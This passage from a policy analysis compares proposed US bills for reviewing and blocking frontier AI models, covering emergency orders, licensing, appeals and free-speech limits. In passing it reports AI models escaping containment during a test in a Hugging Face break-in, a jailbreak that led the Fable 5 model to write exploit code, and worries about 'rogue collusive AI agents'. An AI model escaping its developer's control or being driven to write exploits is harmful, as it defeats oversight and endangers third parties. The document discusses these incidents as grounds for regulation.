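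Other lawmakers need the framework for their own legislation. In September, California state senator Josh Becker was considering a bill on AI standards and wanted to avoid conflicts with the federal review. "The Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see," he said. Congress had to decide whether to extend the 2015 cybersecurity law, which protects companies from liability when they share information about threats. The clearinghouse depends on that protection, and an official said at its launch in July that without an extension "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

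The risk of helping attackers is a poor reason to withhold the framework from Congress. Members of the intelligence committees routinely handle classified material, and three of the five senators who signed the August letter sit on the Senate Intelligence Committee. The letter expressly allowed for a classified annex. Officials could have shown them the whole document, including test details, in a secure room without publishing it. Protect Democracy alleged on September 1 that Congress had not seen the rules. If that was still true in December, fear of helping attackers can't be the whole explanation.

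Publication would also do less than some critics hope. Officials restricted Anthropic's models in June under export controls, which the framework may not mention, so people who had read it might still not have expected the restrictions. Because the framework is voluntary, officials could probably depart from a published version without breaking any law, although publication would at least let a company show that they had done so.

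## Bills that would put model review into law

A statute would bind officials in a way that a published framework would not. By early December 2026, members of Congress, including one of the five senators, had produced three detailed proposals that would let the government block a dangerous model. None had passed either chamber.

### How the proposals developed

Two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) sponsored the draft.

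The draft applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, these developers would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, issue a safety report before releasing each new frontier model, and report accidents to CAISI. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Trahan's office, lists $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. CAISI would license private testing bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check the models.

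According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the same newspaper, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to act if one of these bodies found a model too dangerous to release. A judge would hear the case before the government could stop the model, which would give a company more protection than any of the later bills but would be slow in an emergency.

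The draft drew objections because it would have preempted, or overridden, some state laws. For three years it would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but harmful on balance because of the preemption clause.

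On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the bill came seven weeks after the 269-page draft, which is fast for Congress.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, unveiled the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act the same day. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier. An emergency power is probably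 the easiest part of a law to agree on, but passing it alone would give officials the speed they wanted in June without the public standards the senators wanted.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing in 2025. Their bill would make developers above a certain level of computing power submit models to the Energy Department before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September 2026 they pressed congressional leaders for a vote, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Other senators were negotiating a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe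 models*.

### How the three main bills would work

The three most developed proposals in December were Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and Schiff's MONITOR Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

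**The FRONTIER Act** relies most on private checking. The July version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and later substantial modifications. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, explains that a developer's heavier duties depended on how much it and its affiliates had spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. A large developer would hire an auditor to certify that it was following its own published safety framework. According to a defence of the bill from the Foundation for American Innovation, a licensed verifier would also judge whether a very large developer's framework was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk.

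The July bill also let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company that made it, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Trahan's revision would no longer override stronger state laws. It still sets no binding federal safety standards, so a company's obligations would depend heavily on its own framework and its verifier's judgment. Obernolte has not joined the revised bill, though Trahan said they were still talking.

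**The SAFE AI Act** comes from Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2, but had not yet introduced it as a bill.

Under this draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, presumably including a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

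The draft goes further than the others in regulating research. It would let CAISI require a company to set and obey limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The senators ask about nothing comparable in their nine questions.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models broke out during a test. Requiring more testing before internal use would therefore have helped only if the rule also covered how a company contains the models it is testing. On-site evaluators could check that containment if the law assigned them to do so.

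**The MONITOR Act**, which Schiff introduced on December 3, is a licensing bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would evaluate the models. According to Schiff's release, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill targets the most advanced and most dangerous AI development.

The table sets the three against the senators' questions about standards (1), outside experts (4), fair procedure (5) and the criteria for restrictions (6).

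| | FRONTIER | SAFE AI | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered (question 1) | In the July version, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier models, before internal use or release | Advanced models, before release |
| Safety standard (question 1) | The company's own framework, which a verifier assesses | Standards that the government sets | The conditions for approval |
| Who evaluates, and the role of outside experts (question 4) | Licensed private verifiers and auditors | Mainly government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organisations |
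| Notice and appeal (question 5) | Ordinary court review, unless the law limits it | The same; the sponsors also promise due process | The same |
| What stops a model (question 6) | In the July version, an order over an imminent catastrophic risk | A finding of unacceptable danger, or an emergency order | The lack of an approval |
| Who probably has to prove the case | The government | The developer on meeting the standards; the government on an emergency | The developer |
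| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The row on proof is an inference from how each system works. When nobody knows whether a model is safe, a company can release it under FRONTIER but not under MONITOR. SAFE falls between them, depending on how demanding the standards are.

FRONTIER's computing threshold is the most predictable way to decide which models the law covers. Before training starts, a developer can work out how much computing power it will take, whereas only the government knows the hacking score that brings a model under Executive Order 14409. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. In Anthropic's tests, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit that had alarmed officials in June. The NSA's tests directly measure hacking ability, which is what worries officials.

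Question 6 remains the hardest to answer. A company can't tell from a phrase such as "unacceptably dangerous" whether one jailbreak is enough to force a product off the market. The regulator would have to specify that in published rules, and a bill could set a deadline for them.

### Whether Schiff's bill follows from the letter

Schiff signed the letter on August 3 and proposed compulsory approval on December 3. Hashim and colleagues wrote that his bill in effect formalises the Trump administration's current approach. The bill does not necessarily contradict the letter, which criticised that approach mainly for being secret and unpredictable. A licensing law could fix both problems.

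Approval before release arguably also serves the customers the senators were worried about. A bank loses little by waiting two more weeks for a new model, but it can lose a great deal if officials withdraw one it already depends on. Careful review before release should make sudden withdrawals rarer, but it can't rule them out, since Fable 5 passed extensive testing before its safeguards failed.

Still, the bill goes beyond the letter. The senators asked for standards and appeals when the government restricts a model, but they did not ask it to restrict every advanced model until a regulator approves it. They also warned that developers might delay releases and that customers might turn to Chinese models, and a licensing system adds some delay to every launch. Schiff can defend that delay, but only with arguments that aren't in the letter.

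Schiff's views seem to have changed as the evidence about unreleased models got worse. On July 23 he and Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican, introduced a bill to help AI companies share information about security threats, including distillation by foreign rivals, with protections against anti-competitive behaviour (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). By September 13, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) was writing about researchers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents", and he wanted a much stricter law that put independent monitors inside every AI company.

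Mark Kelly has moved in a similar direction. In November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their strongest models could not be safely released. Kelly responded, "We need safeguards and independent examiners in these companies, now" (quoted in Mills 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). His call for examiners fits SAFE's evaluators at least as well as MONITOR's approvals, and he did not endorse either bill in that statement. Gillibrand, Warner and Coons are not publicly known to have backed any of the three bills. All four senators signed a letter calling for a law, so they support legislation in general, but their signatures are not evidence that they support licensing.

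### A jailbreak three days after release

This is roughly what happened with Fable 5: three days after the model's release, an outside researcher reported a narrow jailbreak. With it, the model found several known software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could act that afternoon, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. One exploit that weaker public models can also write would almost certainly not meet that standard, so the model would stay on the market while the company fixed the problem. The bill gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, though a narrow jailbreak might not qualify as a serious incident.

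If the secretary issued an order anyway, the company could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, an option Anthropic did not have in June. The act would apply to a new regulator unless Congress exempted the regulator, as Congress did for most export control work. A judge could suspend the order within days and would expect to see the evidence behind it.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the same secretary could probably stop the model. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs said the emergency power covers models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Officials believed they faced such a danger on June 12. The company could go to court here too, but would have a harder case because the secretary would not have to predict a catastrophe.

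SAFE's advantage is that the government's own evaluators would already be on site. They could reproduce the jailbreak on Friday and test a repair over the weekend, so a shutdown might last three days rather than 18. However, most of the draft would take effect only 18 months after it became law, while the emergency power would start almost immediately. The secretary could therefore halt a model before most of the new system existed, and that shutdown could look a lot like the one in June, but with a firmer legal basis.

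Under a licensing law such as MONITOR, the dispute would be over withdrawing an approval the company already had. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem before suspending the licence. The Act makes an exception when public safety requires faster action, and officials would surely invoke it.

Even if FRONTIER became law, a secretary who couldn't meet its test could still send an is-informed letter under export control law, unless Congress closed off that option. The company could argue that a specific law on frontier models should prevail over a general one on exports, but its model might be offline in the meantime. The simplest fix is a clause applying the same limits to any power that officials use to restrict a model. The Center for American Progress has asked for such a clause and wants it to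 cover open-weight models too.

### Emergency orders, appeals and free speech

The Constitution doesn't require a hearing before every emergency order. In Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors shut down a coal mine at once if it put the public in immediate danger. The mine's owner got a hearing afterwards and could ask for temporary relief, and officials had to rule on that request within five days.

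Congress could copy this almost directly for AI models. An order could take effect at once, state its reasons in writing, and expire after perhaps two weeks unless officials showed a judge that the danger remained. That would give officials the speed they wanted in June and the company the time limits the senators asked about in question 5.

Requiring approval before release raises the harder problem of prior restraint. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required films to be approved before they were shown. The Court held that a censor must decide quickly and, to stop a film, must go to court and prove that the law doesn't protect it. If the same rule applied to AI models, a licensing law that made the developer prove its case and wait indefinitely would probably be unconstitutional.

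Courts came close to deciding a similar question in the 1990s. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a government licence to publish encryption code online, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules and the rehearing never took place. The panel's ruling is therefore not binding, though it shows how judges might reason.

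Supporters of licensing would reply that the government already approves medicines and aircraft before sale. The comparison holds only if the regulator judges dangerous capabilities and not opinions, so a sensible licensing bill would list the risks the regulator may consider, bar it from considering viewpoints, and set a short deadline for its decision. FRONTIER is less vulnerable to a free-speech challenge because it doesn't make every developer wait for permission.

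Using private verifiers raises a smaller legal question. In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a federal agency to rely on a private company because the agency kept the final decision. Having verifiers report to the Commerce Department should therefore be legal, but letting a verifier's refusal automatically keep a model off the market would be easier to challenge.

### Delay, capture and expert staff

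Delay is the most common objection to licensing. Dean Ball's argument that each lost week is expensive applies most strongly to MONITOR, because it would require approval for every advanced model. A statutory deadline would help, but somebody would still have to bear the consequences when the regulator missed it. A company could then release its model anyway under OpenAI's plan, but would have to wait under a strict licensing law. A bill could instead make the regulator ask a court for more time, which would at least force it to explain the delay.

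Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, but they think its biggest problem is that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. Regulators need time to hire people and write standards. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's disputes with the government both began and ended within one month, and a standard that arrives in mid-2028 may describe models that nobody uses any more.

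Large companies could also shape a law to suit themselves. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk.

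This test would almost certainly have prevented the June shutdown. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. That depends on how much power the government already has. If export control law doesn't cover remote access to a model, Anthropic's draft would give officials a power they currently lack. That power would still be narrow, and it fits poorly with Amodei's call in June for a law to block any frontier model that fails high safety standards.

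An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected policy proposals the company had been promoting since June. After the backlash, the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The episode suggests that regulatory capture is a real risk, but also that publicity can limit it, since the leak allowed critics to attack the draft.

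Private verifiers face a related temptation to be lenient, because a company that chooses and pays its own verifier can look for one that is less strict. Licensing verifiers helps if the regulator is willing to revoke licences. SAFE avoids the payment problem by using government evaluators, but evaluators who work inside a company every day may come to share its views, and some will hope to work there later.

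The Institute for Security and Technology worried, in response to OpenAI's plan, that the government may not have enough experts to review models itself. But the institute also pointed out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. A few dozen good evaluators might be enough. Supporters of FRONTIER reply that the specialists already work in the private sector and that a law should use them. Even so, someone in government has to judge the verifiers, and critics of the July bill complained that it barely described the office that would do so.

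The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, suggests another source of experts that could be used without a new law. Liu objects that under Executive Order 14409 the director of the NSA both sets the test and decides which models meet the threshold, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres do long-term research for the government. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

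The centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their government agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Liu concedes that another layer of assessment would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts. This is a good partial answer to the senators' fourth question, but although the centres would be independent of the developers, they would not be independent of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and has spent much of the year fighting Anthropic in court.

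Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A hospital network or a power company could then see whether it qualified for early access. The administration could adopt both ideas without Congress, but the next president could drop them the same way. Neither would help a company appeal against a shutdown.

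### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats will control both the House and the Senate in the Congress that opens in January 2027. The current bills will expire when this Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Some Democrats didn't want to wait, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year, Mills reported. But there was very little time left.

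These proposals should at least get a hearing under the new majority. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would be in line to chair it. In October she published principles for AI legislation that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A federal testing role is compatible with all three bills, so the principles don't show which one she would choose.

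Passing a law will be much harder than holding a hearing. Even with the 56 Senate seats Hickenlooper thought possible, Democrats would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 most bills require. Trump, who has preferred voluntary commitments so far, could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Congress looks very unlikely to turn MONITOR as it stands into law over his objections before 2029.

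Model review has some Republican support. Maloy sponsors the SAFE draft, Hawley has his own bill for compulsory testing, and Obernolte backed emergency orders in July. State law may be the main obstacle to a deal. Maloy praised the SAFE draft for letting Utah set its own safeguards, and the three leading bills all protect stronger state laws. But overriding those laws is much of what the industry hoped to gain from federal legislation, and the Senate negotiators' September draft would have overridden them.

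Democrats also disagree among themselves about how far to go. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who votes with them, wants Congress to halt advanced AI development. The most likely compromise is probably closer to the July version of FRONTIER, with mandatory incident reports, outside evaluation and a narrow emergency power. Trump might sign such a law if it gave his officials stronger legal authority than they had in June. Its value to the five senators would depend on whether it also made those officials publish their standards and answer to a court.
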